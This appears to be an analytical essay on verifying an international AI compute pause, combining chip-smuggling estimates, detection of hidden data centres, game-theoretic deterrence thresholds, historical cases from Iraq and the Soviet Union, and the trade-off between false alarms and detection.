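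The more buildings resemble the hidden cluster, the less likely a given number of inspections is to find it. Suppose the inspecting state can make 100 challenge inspections a year and has no way to rank the candidates. If 300 buildings in the country could be the hidden cluster, the state has a 33% chance of visiting the right one that year, just above the 32% that deterrence requires in Gan's game. If 10,000 buildings could be, its chance is 1%, and it would need 3,200 inspections a year to reach the threshold, which no government is likely to accept. A tip that cut the list from 10,000 to 100 would let the state exceed the threshold with its original 100 inspections.

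The inspecting state can use satellites without asking anyone, but it needs permission to fly aircraft in the inspected state's airspace and help from that state's power companies to get electricity records. A government that is hiding a cluster can refuse both, or supply false records. A refusal might be suspicious, but it would be a breach only if a treaty gave the inspecting state a right to the flights or the records.

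All these figures describe sites that nobody was hiding. Active concealment would lower them, but public research gives no basis for estimating by how much. Koopmanschap and Barten call the subject under-investigated.

### Counting chips

Chip accounting does not require finding a building, and the research institute Epoch AI has tried it with public information. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78%, to the companies that own them. It attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners.

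Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could also trace many of the remaining chips, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

That bound holds only if the recorded owners declare all their chips. Tracing a chip to a company does not reveal its location, and Epoch AI's separate search for large data centres found sites holding only 15% of the world's chips. A government cheating with the help of its own companies could take chips from the 15.7 million with recorded owners as easily as from the rest. Inspectors would catch this through accounting only if they compared each company's purchases with the chips in its buildings.

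One such comparison has already found a gap of about 50,000 chips. Epoch AI cites press reports that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia counted about 86,000 at the company's sites. The missing chips may have gone to China, but the count doesn't prove it, and Epoch AI says it is possible that none did.

Smuggling shows how reliable the records are when people try to get around them. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers had supplied China with between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's computing power and 3% of the world's.

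Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. The first begins with diversion, the point at which chips leave legal trade. Indictments and press investigations describe cases totaling nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. The researchers reduced that figure to allow for false or exaggerated allegations and chips that never arrived, then raised it to account for unreported cases. This gave a median of about 530,000.

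The second estimate starts with resale in China, where selling the chips is legal and dealers have to be visible enough for customers to find them. Reporters had counted the dealers and learned roughly how much some of them sold. Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers by their average sales and added something for buyers who went around them, which gave a median of about 700,000. It then combined the two estimates, giving more weight to the diversion estimate because it is based on specific cases.

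The largest unknown is the share of smuggling that is detected. A confirmed count of 100,000 smuggled chips implies a true total of 1 million if investigators detect 10% of the trade, but 125,000 if they detect 80%. Epoch AI assumes a detection rate in roughly this range, with a median of 25%, based partly on the rates for tax evasion (about 25%) and corporate fraud (about 33%). The median is an informed assumption, because nobody has measured the rate for chips.

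Two cases account for about nine-tenths of the chips on the diversion list. In the larger one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of chips. If investigators had missed that case, the list would have included half as many chips.

An earlier estimate gives these numbers some support. *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National* (2025), a release from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives an estimate of between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips smuggled in 2024. Epoch AI's median for the same year is 169,000, well within that range. But Epoch AI modelled its resale estimate closely on CNAS's work, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent.

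These figures do not measure hidden clusters, because smuggled chips may be in well-known Chinese data centres, and their owners could declare them when an agreement took effect. But American sales records would place the chips somewhere else, so nobody could tell from those records if China left them off its register. The gap between the low and high estimates is 1.3 million H100-equivalents, enough for 13 clusters of 100,000. An inspecting state that knew China's total only to within this range could not use it to tell whether one such cluster was missing.

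Catching smugglers is also easier than catching a hidden cluster in time. Epoch AI points out that investigators who catch a repeat offender can often trace earlier shipments too. This improves estimates of past smuggling, but it happens after the chips have arrived.

### What a prepared state could divert

Governments that had signed an agreement could demand records that Epoch AI never sees, and Plan A relies on this. According to *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a consultant's summary of the plan, declarations would begin with companies that had bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents. Within a year they would cover every company with more than about 2,800, or 0.001% of the world's computing power.

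In the scenario, investigators still cannot trace about 1% of chip sales to a final location, mostly because smugglers kept no record of their customers or owners had scrapped the chips. Satellite images then reveal data centres containing half of the untraced chips. The two governments offer cash and an amnesty to anyone who comes forward with the rest.

The chance of finding a hidden cluster is probably lower than 50%. Many of the untraced chips would belong to people who weren't trying to hide a data centre, whereas a state that deliberately kept chips back would try to be in the half that the satellites missed. If Koopmanschap and Barten are right about size, that half would also contain most of the small sites.

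The AI Futures Project made a separate estimate of deliberate cheating in a supplement to Plan A. It assumes that China competently diverts chips starting a year before the agreement, and that the United States competently carries out the plan's policies. It estimates with 80% confidence that China could then obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The median estimate is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

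Hamamoto's figures imply a world total of about 280 million H100-equivalents at that point in the scenario. The range would then be about 280,000 to 3.9 million, or 0.1% to 1.4% of the total, and the median would be about 0.5%. The 1.5% of chips that Astral Codex Ten describes as untracked is slightly above the top of the range, so it is closer to a bad case than to the group's central guess.

The interval depends heavily on its conditions. The result could exceed 1.4% if a state started three years ahead or the American government enforced the rules badly. The evidence also has to stay ambiguous, but it could still raise strong suspicion. The project's members disagreed about covert projects while writing the plan and say they are still substantially uncertain.

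Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips make up about 3% of world computing power today, compared with at most 1.4% in the Plan A range. But Epoch AI's figure includes chips whose owners might declare them, while the Plan A range covers only chips that a state could keep hidden and assumes far better enforcement. The Plan A range is less reassuring in absolute terms, because its median is more than twice Epoch AI's 660,000. The world would have many more chips by then.

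The 1.5 million figure also doesn't account for the chance that the United States would find the chips once China started using them. Running all of them would take around 1,500 MW, more than the largest AI data centre in operation draws today. No state could expect to hide that much power use in one place, so China would have to divide the chips among many sites.

### Combining channels and splitting clusters

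Verification plans usually rely on several ways of finding a cluster, since any one of them is likely to fail. Suppose satellite images, chip records and human informants each have an independent 15% chance of exposing it. The chance that all three fail is 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85, or 61%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 39%. Together they would deter a state with a 32% threshold, although none would alone.

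Like the calculations for repeated searches, this one assumes that failures are independent. That is doubtful, because the same government is trying to defeat all three channels. If it is careful enough to hide its chip purchases, it will probably also be careful about whom it employs.

For example, suppose 70% of hidden clusters are so well protected that no channel can find them, and each channel has a 50% chance of finding any of the rest. Each channel still finds 15% of all clusters, but the three together find only 87.5% of the vulnerable 30%, which is 26% of the total and below the 32% threshold. Even a hundred such channels could not find more than 30%, whereas ten independent channels with the same 15% chance each would find 80%.

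Evidence from one channel can also make another more effective, which the simple formula leaves out. If an informant names a town, satellite analysts can narrow their search to a few dozen buildings, and an intelligence agency can use a gap in the chip records to decide which company's employees to approach. An inspectorate that shares evidence between channels could therefore do better than 39%, although one that runs each search separately would do worse than that against a careful state.

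Informants are more likely to appear at large sites that run for a long time. Suppose each employee has a one in 500 chance of reporting the site in any year. With 200 employees, the chance of at least one report is 33% in a year and 70% over three years. With 20 employees, it is only 4% in a year. These figures again assume independence, but a government that frightens one employee into silence has probably frightened the rest.

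Splitting a cluster makes each site harder to find but gives the inspecting state more sites to look for. If a single large site has a 60% chance of discovery and each of ten smaller ones has a 5% chance, the inspecting state has a 40% chance of finding at least one of the ten, so splitting helps the inspected state. If each small site has a 9% chance instead, the chance of finding at least one is 61%, and splitting does not help.

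Further splitting has the same problem. A hundred sites with a 1% chance each would have a 63% chance of at least one discovery, slightly worse for the state than a single site. Koopmanschap and Barten's finding that detection drops sharply below 10,000 H100-equivalents suggests that splitting around that size would often reduce the overall chance of discovery. Their evidence doesn't establish whether splitting still helps among much smaller sites, where the chance per site is already low.

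The same arithmetic limits what a state could do with the 1.5 million H100-equivalents in Plan A's median estimate. At 10,000 per site, they would fill 150 sites. To keep the chance of any discovery below 32%, each site could have at most about a 0.26% chance of being found. Sites of that size are mostly detectable, so this would be hard to achieve unless concealment worked extremely well. A state might therefore acquire many more chips than it would risk switching on.

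A state that used only 100,000 of the chips, in ten such sites, could tolerate a 3.8% chance of discovery at each. That seems more achievable, though nobody has evidence on whether it is. Finding one site would also expose only a tenth of the chips. This would prove cheating, which may be enough to trigger penalties, but the inspecting state would still have to find the other nine sites.

### Training spread over many small sites

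Developers normally train a large model in one place because the chips have to exchange results constantly over very fast links. In distributed training, groups of chips in different places each work on part of the data and exchange results over slower connections. This is less efficient, but a hidden training run would not need one large building that a satellite could find.

The MIRI draft forbids secretly linking groups of chips that are each too small to declare, but the ban is hard to enforce if owners can deny that a group found by inspectors is part of anything larger. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) treats this as a loophole in the draft's original definition of a cluster.

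The researcher reviewed published experiments and built a simulator to predict how well such a network could train a model. As a result, MIRI added the memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the memory of 16 H100s, to its definition. In the simulations, this change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training an advanced model over such a network and requires five times as many sites. The simulations extrapolate from experiments to networks larger than anyone has tried, so both figures could be some way off.

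MIRI estimates that splitting up a cluster to hide it would require tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one, and considers it highly unlikely that anyone could keep this secret. A simple calculation seems to support that conclusion. If there were 20,000 sites and each had a one in 10,000 chance of discovery, inspectors would have an 86% chance of finding at least one.

Inspectors who find a site must also recognise what it is. A dozen chips in a rented room would be legal on their own, so inspectors would have to connect them to the other sites. If they did so for one discovered site in 20, the chance of exposing the network would fall from 86% to about 10%. MIRI expects that challenge inspections might turn up evidence linking one site to the rest, and a single such link could expose the whole network. Its case therefore depends on how often inspectors could make that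 link, but it gives no figure for this.

The argument about technicians also applies more strongly to a company or a criminal group than to a government. Governments have kept large weapons programmes secret for years by vetting staff, limiting what each person knows and threatening prison.

Chip accounting may be the best defence. A network of 20,000 sites with 16 H100s each would need 320,000 unrecorded chips. If governments located nearly every chip when the agreement began, as the MIRI draft intends, few states would have enough unrecorded chips to build one. Governments could not assume this today, because even the low end of Epoch AI's smuggling estimates is close to 320,000.

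### Iraq before 1991

Nuclear inspection in Iraq shows what can happen when inspectors check a declaration carefully but look nowhere else. Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly visited the sites Iraq had declared, especially the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad, and found the nuclear material on Iraq's list in place.

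The inspectors' findings about the listed material were accurate. But over the 1980s Iraq also built a large secret programme to produce enriched uranium for a bomb. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that the inspectors did not visit, and some at sites that Iraq had never declared, including a large enrichment plant at Tarmiya. Iraq's declaration was correct as far as inspectors could check it, but badly incomplete.

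National intelligence agencies did only slightly better than the inspectors. They knew that Iraq wanted a bomb, and they had satellites and informants, but the American target list included only two nuclear sites when the Gulf War air campaign began in January 1991. Inspectors later identified more than twenty. The agencies missed most of the programme partly because Iraq was enriching some of its uranium with large electromagnets, a method that the United States had abandoned after the Second World War and that few analysts expected.

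The full extent of Iraq's programme came out because Iraq invaded Kuwait and lost the war that followed. The UN Security Council then gave inspectors far wider access than any ordinary treaty allowed, and a defector and foreign intelligence helped them decide where to go. None of this would have happened if Iraq had stayed at peace, so the discovery is weak evidence of how likely detection was when its government decided to cheat.

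One case is not enough to estimate a percentage, and the historical record is biased. It omits secret programmes that were never discovered, and it may omit plans that governments dropped for fear of discovery. The comparison with chips is also imperfect. Satellite images have improved enormously since 1991, and a hidden cluster in use has to draw power continuously. But a building full of chips may look like any other warehouse, while uranium enrichment leaves traces that inspectors can pick up with a cloth wipe.

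The IAEA already had a right to request special inspections outside the declared sites, but it never used that right in Iraq before the war. It would have needed a reason to suspect a particular place, and it had no satellite images or intelligence service of its own to provide one. In 1997 its member states agreed on the Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplement to their inspection agreements that requires broader declarations and gives inspectors access to more places.

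## What a secret cluster could gain

A 26% chance of finding a hidden cluster is more than enough to deter a government with little to gain from one, but does almost nothing to deter a government that expects the cluster to win it lasting control. The table shows how the deterrence threshold rises with the ratio of the gain from undetected cheating (G) to the loss on exposure (L), and how many searches an inspecting state would need to reach it if each had an independent 25% chance of success.

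| G/L | Deterrence threshold (p*) | Searches needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 1 |
| 0.47 (Gan's payoffs) | 32% | 2 |
| 1 | 50% | 3 |
| 3 | 75% | 5 |
| 10 | 91% | 9 |
| 100 | 99% | 17 |

A government that thought a secret lead would settle world politics permanently might value that lead at many times the most it could lose, so almost no feasible probability of detection would deter it.

Gan's payoffs never reach that point. The threshold stays below 70% however highly a government values control, because a state that complies keeps half of the control, and exposure puts that half at risk in a dangerous race. Without a risk of catastrophe, that ceiling disappears. Exposure then lowers a state's payoff by only 0.6, the extra burden of racing, and the threshold is 70% if control is worth 4, 85% if it is worth 8 and 94% if it is worth 20. So a government that doesn't believe in AI catastrophe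 is much harder to deter than one that does, even if both want the same things.

### What half a million chips can do

In one branch of Plan A, China cheats with about 500,000 H100-equivalents, when the world has some 200 million. The plan's team gives a median estimate that China could divert 1.5 million, three times as many. The team did not account for detection in that estimate, as one member points out in the comments on *Additional research for Plan A*.

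The team expects a secret project to progress slowly because computing power is a key driver of AI progress. In the comments on *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a team member estimates that the project would have about a thirtieth of the computing power that the leading labs had before the deal, which implies roughly 15 million H100-equivalents for a leading lab. Astral Codex Ten reports that the team estimates a cheater would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

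According to a rule of thumb from the same team, ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, about five times faster. Tom Davidson cites the rule in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique of the plan. Applied to a hidden project with less computing power, it gives a rough estimate of how long the project would need for work that a leading lab could finish in a year.

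| Hidden H100-equivalents | Share of a leading lab's computing power | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 1/30 | 11 years |
| 1.5 million | 1/10 | 5 years |
| 3 million | 1/5 | 3 years |

The top row agrees with the team's estimate of a decade. But Astral Codex Ten gives that estimate for a cheat who has hidden 1.5% of the world's chips (3 million out of 200 million), and by this rule that project would need only about three years. The one-year baseline is Davidson's illustration, and nobody has tested the rule on projects this small, so the team's full model may well give a different result. Still, the reassuring estimate of a decade seems to depend on the cheat having lost most of its chips to detection before it starts. Chips also wear out. If they last about five years, a project that needs eleven years would have to replace all its chips at least once, from factories that both governments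 watch.

In a comment on *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, the same team member estimates a roughly 10% chance that a hidden project would reach "TED-AI" before 2040 without anyone finding it. TED-AI is the team's name for AI that outperforms the best human experts at practically every intellectual task. The AI Futures Project argues that a covert project with less than a 10% chance of victory would not be worth attempting.

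That conclusion depends on payoffs as well as a probability, and we can use Gan's payoffs. Suppose a hidden cluster lowers a state's payoff by 0.1 compared with honest pausing, far less than a full national programme would. Success is then worth 3.7, unnoticed failure 2.4, and exposure 1.0, against 2.5 for complying. With a 10% chance of success and no chance of exposure, cheating averages 2.53. A chance of exposure of about 2% removes that advantage. If control is worth 8 instead of 4, the chance of exposure has to be about 9%, which is still modest. The argument holds up if the 10% is right, but if the chance of success is 30%, deterrence requires a 21% chance of exposure even when control is worth only 4.

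The team also thinks there is about a 50% chance that the deal will dissolve or badly degrade by 2040, and compares the two risks to show that covert projects are the smaller worry. But a state might see the same estimate as a reason to build a hidden cluster. If the deal failed, even a secret project that had not reached TED-AI would give its owner a head start in the race that followed.

Some readers of the plan doubt that computing power constrains a hidden project as tightly as this. One commenter points out that a human brain runs on roughly one petaFLOP per second (a thousand trillion operations), about the same as a single H100. By that comparison, 1.5 million chips could run more than a million brains' worth of computation, if somebody knew how to write the program. The team replies that sudden leaps to designs that need far less computing power than the leading labs use have been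 rare, and that people have long tried to copy the brain without success. That is a fair argument about the odds in any one year, but it is weaker over a decade in which, by the plan's own design, very capable AI systems would be available to help with research.

### Algorithms that reach the hidden project

A state that hides chips can still learn from others' research. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly fall in computing needs. If a hidden project benefited fully from that fall, then after only about three years it could match what the leading labs could do when the deal began, even with one-thirtieth of their chips.

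Plan A's response is to deliberately slow progress in algorithms and let AI improve mainly through more computing power, which doesn't leak. If the yearly gain from algorithms fell from threefold to an illustrative 1.5-fold, the same shortage would take more than eight years to make up. Plan A's team also wants the agreement to start early. One member considers covert projects much more worrying if the deal begins when AI is already speeding up AI research, because a covert project would then start with better algorithms. The scenario starts a year before AI can fully automate coding, and he thinks an earlier start would be better still.

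The plan also requires companies to publish their new algorithms, and a joint body then decides which ones are too dangerous to use. A defector could read the banned ones, and Davidson worries that it could use all of them almost at once and gain a large capability advantage. He would rather limit chip production and let software advance slowly, but admits that software is more likely than hardware to leak to covert projects. To reduce this risk, he suggests improving security, favoring algorithms that work only on very large clusters, and fitting software so closely to the declared chips that it runs badly on anything else.

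Leaks also reduce the value of a secret lead. If a hidden project can read its rivals' methods, its rivals can probably reproduce its result once they know it is possible, so the cheater would have to act before they did so.

### Turning a lead into an advantage

A state gains nothing from a better model trained in secret until it uses the model. If it uses the model to build factories, robots or weapons, other governments will notice. Computer intrusion and intelligence analysis are easier to hide, but they may bring only a modest advantage.

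With Gan's payoffs, a modest advantage doesn't justify a secret cluster. If a country that advanced alone took only part of the control, and everything else stayed the same, it would need at least 78% to do better than by complying, even if nobody ever found the cluster. A small project that cost little and added nothing to the risk of catastrophe would break even at 53%. If such a project raised a state's share from 50% to 60%, G would be 0.26 and the threshold 15%, well below the 32% for a complete victory.

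The larger gain would come from using the hidden cluster together with the declared ones. Under Plan A, total computing power grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and about another hundredfold by 2040. Applying the team's rule of thumb to that growth, Davidson estimates that an intelligence explosion that would have lasted a year would last about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. He is concerned that a government could seize its own declared data centres and use them to break the agreement. It could do this without a hidden cluster, but having one could help it prepare by letting it test the banned algorithms and find out which ones work. The gain would then depend on how quickly the other side could shut down the declared data centres, and very little on the hidden cluster's share of the world's chips, which is a quarter of a percent.

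An agreement that kept every declared data centre small would leave much less to seize. But no declared project could then outpace a secret one, and the same 500,000 chips would make up the most powerful AI project in the world.

### The catastrophe that the cheater shares

If a secret project loses control of its AI, the state that ran the project suffers along with everyone else. A government that put the danger of one country advancing alone at 10%, rather than Gan's 20%, would have a threshold of 44% instead of 32%. If it put the danger at 25%, the threshold would fall to 23%, and at 34% a secret cluster offers no gain, so no inspection is necessary.

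Aarne and Petrie (2025) centre their model on this shared risk in *Part III* of a series on chips with built-in guarantees. Each chip would carry a processor that could prove to outsiders how the chip had worked, or block forbidden uses. Aarne and Petrie make the following assumptions to test whether states would keep to an agreement based on these chips.

1. There are two powers or blocs, and each either keeps the agreement or secretly breaks it.
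2. When one side detects a violation, it abandons the agreement as well, and an unrestricted race begins.
3. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each side, winning the race is worth U(W), and losing it is worth 0.
4. The race ends in catastrophe with probability P(doom), and a catastrophe is worth 0 to both.
5. The side that breaks the agreement first wins with probability P(W|D). This is close to 50% if the other side finds out quickly, and higher if it doesn't.

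Breaking the agreement is therefore worth U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D), and the agreement is stable as long as that is less than 1. Aarne and Petrie assume that U(W) is at most 1.5 and P(doom) is at least 10%, so a state would need more than a 74% chance of winning for cheating to be worth more than complying. They think verification could plausibly detect violations fast enough to make a chance that high very unlikely.

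Their value for winning, U(W), is a compromise. A state that valued territory and resources in proportion to their size would put it between 2 and 10, depending on how much it already expected under the agreement. A state content with its present position would put it near 1. For P(doom), they start from a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, in which the median respondent saw at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They raise this to 10% because the survey allowed for international cooperation and left out disasters such as a war between the racing powers.

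The detection probability, p, enters through the fifth assumption. If an undiscovered hidden cluster always wins and a discovered one leaves an even race, P(W|D) is 1 − p/2, which is below 74% only when p is above 52%. If the undiscovered cluster wins nine times out of ten, the threshold for p falls to 40%. Plan A's estimates of a 10% chance of secret victory and an even race otherwise would give the cheat a 55% chance of winning overall, well short of 74%.

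Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that the conclusion is fragile. If U(W) is 2, at the bottom of the range for a state that values resources in proportion to their amount, the cheat needs only a 56% chance of winning, barely more than Plan A's estimates would give it. If an undiscovered cluster always wins, the detection probability has to be 89% to deter cheating. A P(doom) of one third would bring the required probability back to 50%. An inspectorate can influence neither number, and a government might not tell its rivals what it believes about either.

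They mistakenly write that cooperation is stable regardless of the odds of winning if P(doom) is above 1/U(W), but their own inequality gives a threshold of 1 − 1/U(W). The two thresholds are equal when U(W) is 2. If winning is worth 3, the printed formula implies that a P(doom) above 33% is enough to keep cooperation stable, while the inequality requires it to be above 67%.

They also concede that states would rather lose to a human rival than to a machine, although the model values both at 0. A government that could tolerate losing to a rival would be less afraid to race. If that loss were worth 0.3, cheating would become worthwhile at a 68% chance of winning instead of 74%.

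The gain also depends on the design of the agreement. If inspectors only verify what the chips are doing, the other side can respond to a violation by using all its own chips. If mechanisms in the chips enforce the rules, a state that bypasses them faces a rival whose chips are still restricted. Aarne and Petrie expect that this could give the cheating state a larger advantage and make states less willing to sign.

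### Races in which the runners choose the risk

Gan's model and Aarne and Petrie's model both treat the chance of catastrophe as fixed. In *Racing to the precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman make it depend on the competitors' choices. Each team has some level of skill and decides how careful to be. Care slows a team down, the fastest team wins, and disaster is more likely if the winner has been less careful.

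How much care teams take depends on the number of teams, how much skill counts, and enmity, meaning how much worse a team thinks it is for a rival to win than to win itself. When nobody knows anyone's skill, each team's level of safety is the range of skill divided by the number of teams times enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With two teams, a skill range of 1 and full enmity, safety is one half, so the race has a 50% chance of ending in disaster. With half the enmity, both teams take every precaution.

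Hostility therefore makes victory more attractive to a state tempted to hide a cluster, but it also makes the race after exposure more dangerous. If that race had a 50% chance of catastrophe instead of Gan's 40%, the loss on exposure would rise to 1.8 and the threshold would fall to 28%. The threshold falls only if the government expects this higher risk, and a government confident in its own engineers might not.

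Armstrong and colleagues also found that disaster becomes more likely as teams learn more about one another's abilities, which is a problem for a regime built on declarations. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager qualified this finding in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024). In their model, teams become more reckless when they learn that a rival is close and more careful when they learn that it is far away. They also found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead brings a large chance of victory. G is also highest in such races, so a hidden cluster is most tempting when its owner would be most inclined to rush.

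### Cheating as insurance

The argument so far assumes that the inspected state expects its rival to comply. If the state suspects that its rival has a hidden cluster too, cheating also protects it against falling behind.

Let b be the probability that the inspected state assigns to its rival secretly cheating. With Gan's payoffs, and assuming that neither state finds the other's cluster when both cheat, the two choices average:

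complying: 2.5 × (1 − b) + 0.6 × b

cheating: (3.2 − 2.2p) × (1 − b) + 1.0 × b

They are equal when

p* = (0.7 + 0.4 × b/(1 − b)) / 2.2

The insurance is worth 0.4, the difference between racing (1.0) and being left behind (0.6). The calculation also assumes that a complying state does not find its rival's cluster. In the last column of the table, the state instead finds a rival's cluster as often as the rival would find the state's.

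| Belief that the rival is cheating | Threshold if neither finds the other's cluster | Threshold if a complying state can find its rival's |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 32% | 32% |
| 10% | 34% | 33% |
| 30% | 40% | 37% |
| 50% | 50% | 42% |
| 70% | 74% | 52% |

A small suspicion that the other side is cheating barely raises the detection probability needed to deter a state from cheating. Under the middle column's assumptions, once that suspicion exceeds about 79%, no detection probability is enough, because the state thinks it is already in a race. The required probability rises much more slowly in the right-hand column, because a state that can catch a cheat has less need to insure itself by cheating. Each side's right to search therefore reduces its own incentive to cheat as well as the other side's.

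Insurance matters more to governments that care more about control. If control is worth 8, a belief of 10% raises the threshold from 50% to 54%, and a belief of 30% raises it to 66%.

The formula also depends on how likely a government thinks it is that its rival's hidden chips could produce a decisive lead. It might think this unlikely even if it is almost sure that the rival is hiding some chips. Officials who confuse the two beliefs will overestimate how much insurance they need.

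### The Soviet Union after 1972

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, banned the development and possession of biological weapons but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union helped negotiate it, signed it at once, and then greatly expanded its own programme. Much of the new work took place at Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian maker of medicines and vaccines. At its height the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people.

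In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth, but Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who had run one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

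With no inspectors and a plausible cover story, Soviet leaders could expect a low probability of detection, so even a small gain would have tempted them. The case is therefore weak evidence of how large they thought the gain was. Biological weapons were of doubtful military value to a country with thousands of nuclear warheads. The United States had the same opportunity to cheat but had already renounced its programme in 1969, partly because its officials saw little use for the weapons. Soviet scientists, however, had persuaded their leaders that genetic engineering might produce something new and that the country was falling behind in it.

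The other possible explanation for the Soviet programme is suspicion of the United States. Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's second in command before he emigrated in 1992, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues believed the United States was still running a secret programme of its own. The former American diplomat Raymond Garthoff argued in *Polyakov's Run* (2000) that the FBI had used a double agent to feed Moscow false reports that American work was still under way, and that these may have strengthened the Soviet decision to continue. If so, the United States deliberately raised the Soviet estimate of b, and the Soviet Union kept its programme partly as insurance.

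The evidence for that link is circumstantial. Russia has kept the relevant military archives closed, and managers' claims to their staff about American cheating may have been a justification for a decision their superiors had made for other reasons. Retaliation in kind was also poor insurance for a nuclear power. The Soviet military had also run a biological weapons programme for decades before the convention, so no one had to persuade it to start one.

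Inspection did change Alibek's own belief. In December 1991 he visited former American weapons sites as part of a Soviet delegation, found no sign of an active programme, and concluded that the Americans had been telling the truth. By his account, officials in Moscow still wanted the delegation's report to accuse the United States.

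## False alarms and ambiguous evidence

The false alarm probability, α, is the chance that an inspecting state judges a complying state to have cheated. The deterrence threshold of 32% does not account for false alarms.

Evidence about compute is often ambiguous. A steady power load could belong to another industry, and a gap in the chip records could come from bad bookkeeping.

Checks inside declared sites have the same problem. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from MIRI, proposes devices on a data centre's network cables that record a digital fingerprint of the traffic. Inspectors would later pick records at random, and a sealed facility would check whether the declared work explains them. A mismatch might result from a forbidden computation, a bit flipped by a cosmic ray, or checking software that misjudged an unusual case.

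### How much an alarm proves

Suppose the inspecting state thinks there is a 5% chance that its rival has a hidden cluster. Its methods raise an alarm 60% of the time if the cluster exists and 5% of the time if it doesn't. In 1,000 such situations, 50 involve a cluster, and 30 of those set off an alarm. The other 950 produce about 47 false alarms. Only 30 of the roughly 77 alarms, or 39%, therefore come from actual cheating.

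The probability that an alarm indicates cheating depends heavily on how likely cheating was beforehand. If that prior probability is 20%, the rate of cheating when both sides randomise in the basic game, 75% of alarms indicate cheating. If it is 1%, only 11% do. A larger share of alarms will therefore be false under an agreement that deters cheating well.

With Gan's payoffs, abandoning the agreement and returning to the race is worthwhile for the inspecting state only if the probability of cheating is above 79%, so 39% is far too low. A second alarm from an independent method of the same quality would raise the probability from 39% to 88%, which is enough. If the initial probability was 1%, two alarms would raise it only to 59%.

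### The adjusted threshold

False alarms also weaken deterrence, because they make honesty less rewarding. If the inspecting state punishes a complying state by mistake as heavily as it punishes a cheat, the complying state loses L with probability α. Cheating then pays as long as (1 − p) × G − p × L is greater than −α × L, so the threshold becomes

p* = (G + αL) / (G + L)

With Gan's G of 0.7 and L of 1.5, a false alarm probability of 5% raises the threshold from 32% to 35%, and one of 20% raises it to 45%. Heavier penalties lower the threshold towards the false alarm probability but never below it, because a state that expects to be punished as often when it is honest as when it cheats has no reason to be honest.

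An honest party probably loses less than the full L from a false alarm. Avenhaus and Zamir (1994), in *Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy*, assume that an honest party loses less from a false alarm than a cheat loses from exposure. If it loses half as much, the threshold at α = 5% is about 34%.

Each added channel for detecting a cluster can also raise false alarms. Three independent channels that each had a 15% chance of exposing a cluster gave a 39% chance together, which was enough to deter in Gan's game. If each channel also raises a false alarm 5% of the time, and the inspecting state punishes after any alarm, the overall false alarm probability α is 14%. The detection probability needed to deter is then about 42%, so the three channels no longer deter.

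### Choosing the alarm level

The inspecting state has some control over α, because it decides how much evidence counts as an alarm. Nuclear inspectors face this choice when they compare the amount of material recorded in a plant's books with the amount they measure. The two figures rarely match exactly because every measurement is slightly off, so the inspectors have to choose how large a gap will trigger an alarm.

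Avenhaus and Zamir treat the measurement errors as normally distributed. The detection probability is then Φ(μ/σ − z), where μ is the amount diverted, σ is the standard error of the accounts, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and z is the cutoff, measured in standard errors, that honest accounts exceed with probability α. For an inspecting state counting a rival's chips, a standard error of 10,000 H100-equivalents would be far better than anyone can achieve today.

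| False alarm probability | Missing chips that trigger an alarm | Detection if 20,000 are hidden | Detection if 10,000 are hidden | Adjusted threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 30,900 | 14% | 2% | 32% |
| 1% | 23,300 | 37% | 9% | 33% |
| 5% | 16,400 | 64% | 26% | 35% |
| 10% | 12,800 | 76% | 39% | 39% |

A strict standard of proof reduces false accusations but makes cheating harder to detect. The inspecting state can't improve on both without better accounts. In Avenhaus and Zamir's model, it chooses the cutoff for raising an alarm as part of the game. If the cutoff is too high, the other side does better by cheating. If it is lower than necessary, the extra false alarms hurt both sides without deterring more cheating. The best cutoff is where the probability of detection just reaches the adjusted threshold. The resulting false alarm probability is about 0.7% for 20,000 hidden chips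 and about 10%, or 14 times as high, for 10,000.

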